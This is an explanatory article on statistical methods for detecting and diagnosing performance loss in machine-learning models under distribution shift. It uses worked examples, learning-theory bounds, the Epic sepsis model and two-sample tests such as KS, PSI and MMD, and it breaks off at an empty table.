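# Statistical tools for diagnosing AI performance loss under distribution shift

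## What distribution shift is and what a diagnosis has to show

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. A model is a rule that turns an input (a chest X-ray, a patient's record, a typed question) into a prediction, and developers choose the rule that does best on the past examples they have. If the inputs or the correct answers later change, the model's accuracy can fall even though the model itself is the same.

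Statisticians describe this with two populations. The training distribution, written P, is the population from which the training examples came. The deployment distribution, Q, is the population the model meets in use. Both are populations of pairs: an input x and its label y, the correct answer for that input. A loss function ℓ scores one prediction f(x) against its label, and the risk is the average loss over a whole population:

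R(P) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can observe all of P, so developers minimise the average loss on the examples they have, which is called the "empirical risk". In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute performance loss under distribution shift to this step, because it is meant to reduce R(P), while the risk that users face is R(Q).

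Detecting a change also requires a reference set, which is a sample from conditions that somebody has judged normal. This can be the training set, but it doesn't have to be. A hospital could use the records from its first three months with a model, provided someone checked the model's answers in those months.

### A worked example

Take a model that handles inputs from two groups, A and B. Group A might be images from the scanner a clinic owned when it bought the model, and group B images from a newer scanner. The model is right on 90% of A inputs and 60% of B inputs. The training data were 80% A and 20% B, so accuracy over the training distribution is

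0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

In deployment the mix is 40% A and 60% B:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

Accuracy has dropped 12 points, so the risk, measured here as the error rate, has risen from 0.16 to 0.28. Users see 75% more wrong answers than the developers' figure led them to expect. The model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged, but the groups' weights in the average are different. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on language models and shift, lists this pattern as "sub-population shift", in which P and Q contain the same groups in different proportions.

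### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), factors in two ways. The first is P(x)P(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input. The second is P(y)P(x | y), the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs with that label. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon of a cat should still be labeled a cat, although it looks different from a photograph. In medicine, the most common cause is probably a change in the patient population, for instance when a city hospital acquires rural practices.

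For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the inputs are users' prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained models on real English prompts from 2023 and 2024, each drawn from one period, user group or region. They tested each model on prompts from a different period, group or region, against an otherwise identical model whose training prompts matched the test. Another language model judged the responses head to head, and the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. These percentages are not drops in accuracy. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, but the results do show that ordinary variation among users is enough to affect performance.

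In label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey, describes a model that is trained to detect pneumonia on summer chest X-rays and then used in winter, when more patients have the disease. Pneumonia looks the same in both seasons, but a patient with a given X-ray is more likely to have it in winter. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 30% of the patients with the shadow have it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, about 67% of those with the shadow do. A model trained on the summer X-rays will therefore underestimate the risk in winter.

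In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. Medical knowledge also changes. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 1,535 research questions that the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them. In 2011, for example, the evidence could not settle whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it supported a benefit, though perhaps a small one.

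One can measure how often a model gives the old answer. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from points on which a newer clinical guideline contradicts an older one. GPT-5, by now an older OpenAI model, picked the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, rather than collapsing at the date the model's training data end. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues have some direct evidence for that from the public training corpus of OLMo 2, which mentions more recent reviews less often. So P for a language model is weighted towards what people have had longest to repeat, rather than matching the world on the cutoff date.

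Real cases rarely fit one category. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift, and that the patients had also changed, which is a change in the inputs. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses a stricter taxonomy, in which concept shift requires either the inputs or the answer frequencies to stay the same, so the Michigan case could count as "other shift". It seems more useful to call any change in the relation concept shift, even if the inputs also change, and to keep "label shift" for cases like the winter X-rays, where a change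 in frequency explains the whole shift.

Experts can classify the same event differently. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) classify a new laboratory test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, as covariate shift because the readings change. But Finlayson and colleagues note that the newer, more sensitive tests change how doctors should interpret a detectable level. If the same reading now points to a different diagnosis, that is concept shift by the definitions above.

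The A/B example is covariate shift as long as each input's group can be identified from the input itself. If some inputs could come from either group, with different correct answers in each, changing the mix of groups would also change P(y | x).

### Why nobody can simply watch the accuracy

Detecting a drop in accuracy by measuring it directly requires labels from deployment, which Dolin and colleagues describe as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Labels are delayed for any model that predicts the future. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the correct answer may not be known for 30 days. Labels are costly because experts have to supply the correct answer for each case, for as long as the model is in use.

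Some labels never arrive because acting on the model's prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off, the doctors give antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The alert may have been a false alarm, or the antibiotics may have prevented the sepsis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that withholding treatment from a comparison group could settle such cases, but that ethics and regulation often rule this out. For monitoring imaging models, the review also describes using a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports as substitute labels. This costs little, but the extracted labels contain errors, so someone has to check the language model's output too.

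A hospital can count a model's output straight away. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the Epic sepsis model in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not measure accuracy, and these changes do not establish that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and an accurate model would also have raised more alerts.

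Many organisations do not look even this closely. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### The questions a diagnosis answers

Asking whether a model has been hit by distribution shift combines several questions, and the answer to one can mislead about another. If the mix in the example had moved to 95% A and 5% B, the inputs would have clearly changed, but accuracy would have risen to 88.5%. Accuracy can also fall without a change in the inputs. Suppose the mix stays at 80% A and 20% B, but a concept shift cuts the model's accuracy on group A from 90% to 75%. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%, the same as in the original example, but a monitor that checks only inputs would not detect the shift. The remedy here would be new labels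 for A, rather than the additional training examples from B needed in the original case.

For this reason Dolin and colleagues set up separate statistical tests. One tests whether the samples contradict the assumption that the data before and after deployment come from the same distribution. The other tests the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the users choose. If τ is 5 points, a true fall from 84% to 72% is a failure, but a true fall from 84% to 80% is not, however much data confirm it.

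The full set of questions, with the tool for each, looks like this:

| Question | Tool | In the A/B example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the inputs changed? | Two-sample tests for a batch of inputs; out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for single ones | Could chance alone turn 80% A into 40% A? |
| Has accuracy fallen? | Estimates of accuracy from few labels or none | Is the model still right 84% of the time? |
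| Why has it fallen? | Decomposition of the drop | Did the mix change, or did the model get worse on A? |
| How much more change can the model take? | Sensitivity analysis | At what share of B does accuracy become unacceptable? |
| Which training data does the result depend on? | Influence functions | Which training examples lie behind the errors on B? |
| Is the reported figure stable? | The bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on redrawn samples | Would another sample also have given about 72%? |

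Several of these tools have recently entered policy debate. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026), published on 2 March, warns that performance can degrade "quickly and unpredictably" when data shift. It names four means of diagnosis: sensitivity analysis, influence functions, out-of-distribution detection and bootstrapped stability testing. Its fourth recommendation is that any high-stakes deployment should include an explicit evaluation of whether the system is operating on data similar to its training data, and clear evidence of performance under distribution shift. "High-stakes" here covers decisions that affect people's health, liberty, reputation or finances. The society's follow-up, *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), published on 8 July, adds that one-off approval is often weak oversight because performance can drift and developers update their models frequently.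 It says regulators should expect evaluation in the settings where people actually use the systems.

The March paper is a policy statement and doesn't specify which test to run, how much shift to test for or how large a loss to accept. Its fourth recommendation is also difficult to meet for modern models. It requires a comparison with the training data, and the Royal Statistical Society observes in the paper that there is generally no public description of those data. The Society therefore calls for work to extend the statistical tools to such models. A hospital that buys a small model from a vendor willing to share its training records could meet the recommendation today. A hospital that builds a service on a leading language model could still test the model on its own cases to produce evidence of performance under shift, but it would have no direct way to check how closely those cases resemble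 the training data.

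## Why the size of the performance loss is hard to predict

The loss in the A/B example was easy to calculate because the example gave the model's accuracy on each group. Developers often have only the overall figure, and very different models can share it. Every model in this table is right on 84% of inputs from the training mix (80% A, 20% B):

| Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Training mix | Deployment mix (40% A, 60% B) |
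| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 84% | 52% |
| 90% | 60% | 84% | 72% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 80% | 100% | 84% | 92% |

These models all get the same score on an ordinary test, and the mix changes by the same amount for all of them, yet one loses 32 points and another gains 8. The top and bottom rows are the extremes, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Someone who knew the test score and the exact change in the mix could therefore only narrow deployment accuracy to between 52% and 92%.

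### What theory guarantees

Learning theory has a more general version of this calculation, for inputs that don't come in tidy groups. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the deployment error of models that give yes-or-no answers. For any model f in a class H of possible models,

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R(P) is the error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary test estimates. The divergence d(P, Q) measures the change in inputs by its effect on how often models in H disagree. Any two models in H give different answers on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models in H. Calculating it requires no labels, because it only compares models with each other. The last term, λ, is the smallest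 value of R(P) + R(Q) that any single model in H can reach.

The proof compares f with f*, the model with the smallest total error. On deployment inputs, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds their rate on P by at most half the divergence. On P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these together gives the bound.

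In the A/B example, suppose H contains two models that agree on every A input and disagree on every B input. They disagree on 20% of P and 60% of Q, a gap of 0.4. No pair can produce a larger gap if only the mix has changed, so half the divergence is 0.4. The bound is then 0.16 + 0.4 + λ, which is at least 0.56. That is twice the model's actual error of 0.28 and higher than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. The bound is also the same for all four models in the table, including the one that loses nothing, because it has to hold for every model in H and so allows for the worst case, in which a model's errors fall on the inputs that become more common.

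Estimating the λ term, however, requires labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. Ignoring λ means assuming there is no serious concept shift. In the earlier case where the mix stayed the same but accuracy on A fell from 90% to 75%, the divergence is zero, so λ has to account for the whole rise in error, from 0.16 to 0.28.

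Working from samples loosens the bound further. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it gains another term,

4 √( (2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tried out their theory on Amazon reviews, which linear models had to classify as positive or negative from 1,600 words and word pairs. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With δ at 5%, the extra term comes to about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type.

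They left this term out of their calculations, along with λ. Even so, when they applied models trained on book or DVD reviews to reviews of clothing, the distance alone was well above 1/2. They say these figures are not meant as substitutes for the true error. They found that training on more distant product types gave higher error on clothing, so the divergence may help someone choose between sources of training data, but it doesn't predict the performance loss.

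### Accuracy on the line

Actual losses are often much more regular than the theory would suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted one against the other. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. (They first rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, because accuracies bunch up near 100%.)

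The line fit the results closely. R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, was 0.997 across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a later collection built in a similar way. It was 0.996 for 219 models on a similar remake of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy fell under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer, using more of the data or changing the size of the network moved a model along the line rather than off it.

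This is the best evidence that losses are predictable, and it supports a simple policy of choosing the model with the highest test score. But fitting the line requires testing at least a few models on labeled data from the new distribution, although *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which models agree with each other can replace some of those labels. The line can then be used to forecast how another model will perform under the same shift, but not under the next shift, which may have a different line or none.

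Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, one of which resembles the case of the clinic with the new scanner. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, the task is to detect tumours, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the hospitals in their training data, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it, but much of it remained.

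The line can also differ between families of models. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet's labels with 39 trained on images and text. The image-text models often did better on shifted photographs than ImageNet models with similar or higher ImageNet accuracy, so a single line did not fit both groups. For some image-text models, it isn't clear that ImageNet counts as the training distribution, because outsiders don't know exactly what the training data contained.

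### When the correlation turns negative

A higher test score can even go with lower accuracy after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this pattern in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by putting wrong labels in the training data. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They flipped some labels at random and coloured the digits so that the colour partly matched the label. They trained the networks until these fitted every training example, including the wrong ones, and then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on the old and new distributions rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative when more were wrong.

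They repeated this with over 400 models on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the correct label. The correlation was again negative when the label-noise probability was 0.5 and the models had memorised all the training labels. It was positive without the noise. It was also positive, though weaker, when the researchers kept the models from memorising all the labels by stopping training early or using smaller networks.

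The explanation begins with what it takes to memorise a wrong label. The features that really determine the answer point the other way, so the model has to pick out that example by details that are irrelevant to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. These details may do little harm on familiar inputs, but a shift can move many of them at once. For a linear model, under certain conditions, Sanyal and colleagues proved that a random shift makes the model misclassify an input it previously got right with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

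Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the model uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it puts on them. The shift pushes against those weights by γ on average, with spread σ, and C is the largest margin by which the model classifies any input. Suppose every weight is 1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 5. The chance of an error is then at least 46% if the model uses 20 nuisance features, and an error is almost certain if it uses 100.

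In a simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered accuracy under shift. At a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the effect on real images also required a misleading feature and full memorisation. These experiments therefore show that the correlation can reverse, but they are weak evidence about how often it does. More generally, misleading features make forecasts less reliable. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy under shift, found that the methods failed on groups where some attribute was strongly but spuriously correlated with the label, and worked reasonably well on groups without such a correlation.

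### Whether one shifted test predicts another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's good result on one unfamiliar dataset is a sign of general robustness. The study covered two families of openly available language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on seven others at many points during training.

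A plain correlation between scores on two of these test sets would be misleading, because a model that improves on its own task tends to improve on both. For each test set, Boglioni and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that predicts the model's score from its score on the original task at the same moment. They subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores and correlated the differences across the two test sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one test set, it tends to do so on the other.

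No general pattern emerged. Two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size. The scores of the largest models, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples and measured at the point in training where each did best on SNLI itself, illustrate the difficulty (guessing gives 50%):

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
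| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (the original task) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (sentences that share most of their words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 look about equally robust on MNLI, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. Both models are much weaker than today's leading ones, and the study covers a single task, so the pattern might be different for larger systems. Still, these results are a good reason to use several shifted test sets.

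Some losses in language models are much larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The classifier with the best score on public test prompts fell from 91.0% on those prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, perhaps because its training data included some of the public prompts.

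Ordinary differences in subject matter also affect performance. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested such classifiers on violations of online platforms' own rules. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that break a rule with the share of violations that the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 1. On material based on Instagram's policies, the classifiers averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. F1 also depends on how common violations are, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, if impersonation became more common relative to hate speech on a platform, its classifier could perform much worse without having changed, as with groups A and B.

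### Underspecification

Even models with the same design, size and training data can respond differently to a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on the training distribution. Arbitrary choices determine which of these models it returns, and those choices can greatly affect performance on other data.

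A standard epidemic model shows how two versions of a model can fit the same data but make very different predictions. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infections initially grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Data from the first weeks therefore fit both versions equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

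Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, which leaves far more room for models that score alike on the usual test to differ on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the network's starting values. On the usual ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so one seed could easily give 17% and another 22%. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on images with altered contrast and 0.3 on images with altered brightness. A copy's accuracy on the usual test had no detectable correlation with its accuracy on any of these corrupted sets.

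A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, had the same problem. Thirty versions of it averaged 86.2% on the usual test, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their plots include both poor and excellent models, so the pattern mostly reflects large differences in overall quality. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of equal quality, so the test score could predict almost none of the differences between them under shift. The spread also depends on the shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the ResNet-50 copies had an average accuracy of just 25.9%, but the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

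In a medical example from the same paper, similar to that of the clinic's new scanner, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, so the estimates are rough, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that such a large difference in spread would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). A hospital that has validated one version of a model on its own cameras should therefore repeat the check after the vendor retrains it, even if the new version has the same test score.

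### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020 was already performing badly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated its scores for 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 in this study.

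Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model caught. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to distribution shift, because the two AUROCs measure performance on different tasks. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a different definition of when sepsis begins. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect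 sepsis, so a model can score well by following the doctor's judgement and still be of little use as a warning.

Later studies confirmed the poor result and found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. No site reached the low end of Epic's range. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

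The same review covers other Epic models, and the losses vary just as much between those:

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's own figures which of these models would lose performance. The deterioration model lost almost none, while the end-of-life model, which had the highest reported score in the table, lost 0.13. Some of the pooled figures rest on only two or three studies of unusual patients. For example, two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, and the third, of adults aged 65 or older, found a score of 0.82.

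In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so its performance ranged from mediocre to good across health systems even with one definition of sepsis.

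The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still can't copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis. The results also depend on what counts as one prediction, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the AUROC was 0.90 when each visit was counted once, but 0.76 when every score was counted separately. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

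## Testing whether the inputs as a whole have changed

A hospital that is still waiting for labels can at least check whether its inputs have changed. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which compares a reference set with a batch of new inputs and reduces the difference between them to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if both samples came from the same population. The test raises an alarm if the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%, which is also the false alarm rate.

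In the A/B example, we wanted to know whether chance alone could turn 80% A into 40% A. If the mix were still 80/20, a batch of ten inputs would contain four or fewer from A only about 0.6% of the time, so even ten inputs can be enough to raise an alarm. The alarm applies to the whole batch, and deciding whether a particular input is unusual requires a different kind of score.

### One feature at a time

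The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single numerical feature, such as the average brightness of an image. Let F_P(z) be the share of reference inputs with a value of z or less, and F_Q(z) the same share among the new inputs. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

Suppose 30% of the reference images fall below a given brightness but 55% of the new images do, and the gap is smaller at every other brightness. The KS statistic D, which is the largest gap, is then 0.25. With 100 images in each sample, chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the test flags a shift. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, notes that the KS test is less sensitive to changes at the extremes and recommends the related Anderson-Darling test for those. The KS test also needs values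 that have an order, so for categories such as scanner models, a chi-squared test is used to compare the counts.

Banks have long used a different measure, the population stability index (PSI). They face the same delay in labels as hospitals, because a lender may have to wait a year to learn whether a customer defaults. PSI divides a feature into bins or categories. If p_j is the share of the reference set in bin j and q_j is the share of the new batch, then

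PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j / p_j).

For the move from 80/20 to 40/60, this gives

(0.4 − 0.8) ln(0.4/0.8) + (0.6 − 0.2) ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). The PSI of 0.72 is far above 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) use lower thresholds for a significant change, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. PSI becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the samples, for instance if the training data contained no B inputs.

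### Many features at once

Two samples can match on every feature separately and still differ in how the features go together. Bright images might once have been sharp and now be blurred, with the same overall shares of bright and sharp images as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this kind of change. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ from P, and y and y′ from Q,

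MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. In the A/B example, let k be 1 for two inputs from the same group and 0 otherwise. Two training inputs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two deployment inputs with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and a training input and a deployment input with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

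To get a p-value, one pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as that between the original samples. The test compares every input with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

The result of an MMD test also depends on the kernel. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, shifted the ages in a set of US census records by 5 to 20 years. MMD with default settings detected almost none of these shifts, while KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. MMD probably missed the shifts because the other 13 features, which had not changed, dominated the distances between records.

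A classifier can also serve as the test, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The analyst labels the reference inputs 0 and an equal number of new inputs 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on one part to tell old from new, and measures its accuracy on the remaining n inputs. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

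In the A/B example, the best such classifier calls every A input old and every B input new. It is right for 80% of the old inputs and 60% of the new ones, or 70% overall. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5% level would detect the change about 72% of the time with 30 held-out inputs and over 99% of the time with 100. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more inputs for training, which leaves fewer for the test. Looking at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new can also show what has changed.

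### Testing model outputs instead of raw inputs

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If developers ran a KS test on each number, each test would need a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and no single pixel carries much information. MMD also loses power as the number of dimensions grows. Developers therefore often compress the inputs first, or test the outputs of the model they are monitoring.

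Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the comparison that made this approach popular. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, among other changes. They then measured how often each method detected the shift at the 5% level:

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
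| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the model's ten output probabilities did best overall, and a deployed classifier already produces these probabilities. Theory supports this method for label shift, in which the frequencies of the correct answers change but the inputs for each answer stay the same. The model then confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so the frequencies of its predictions depend only on the frequencies of the correct answers. If the matrix of confusion rates is invertible, any change in the frequencies of the correct answers must also change the frequencies of the predictions.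 The method also worked well for other shifts, although the theory doesn't cover them.

Compression can also hide a shift, because many different inputs have the same output. If the model in the A/B example gave the same spread of probabilities for both groups, a test on its outputs would miss the change in the mix. Monitoring systems sometimes test several representations for this reason. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes CheXstray, which applies KS and chi-squared tests to the records attached to medical images, to features of the images and to model outputs. Older tests such as KS and MMD are still in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluated both as implemented in Alibi-Detect, a current monitoring library.

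### Change without harm, and harm without change

All of these statistics measure change in the inputs, which need not match the change in accuracy. For the A/B example, they come out as follows:

| Deployment | PSI | MMD² | Old-or-new classifier | Model's accuracy (was 84%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
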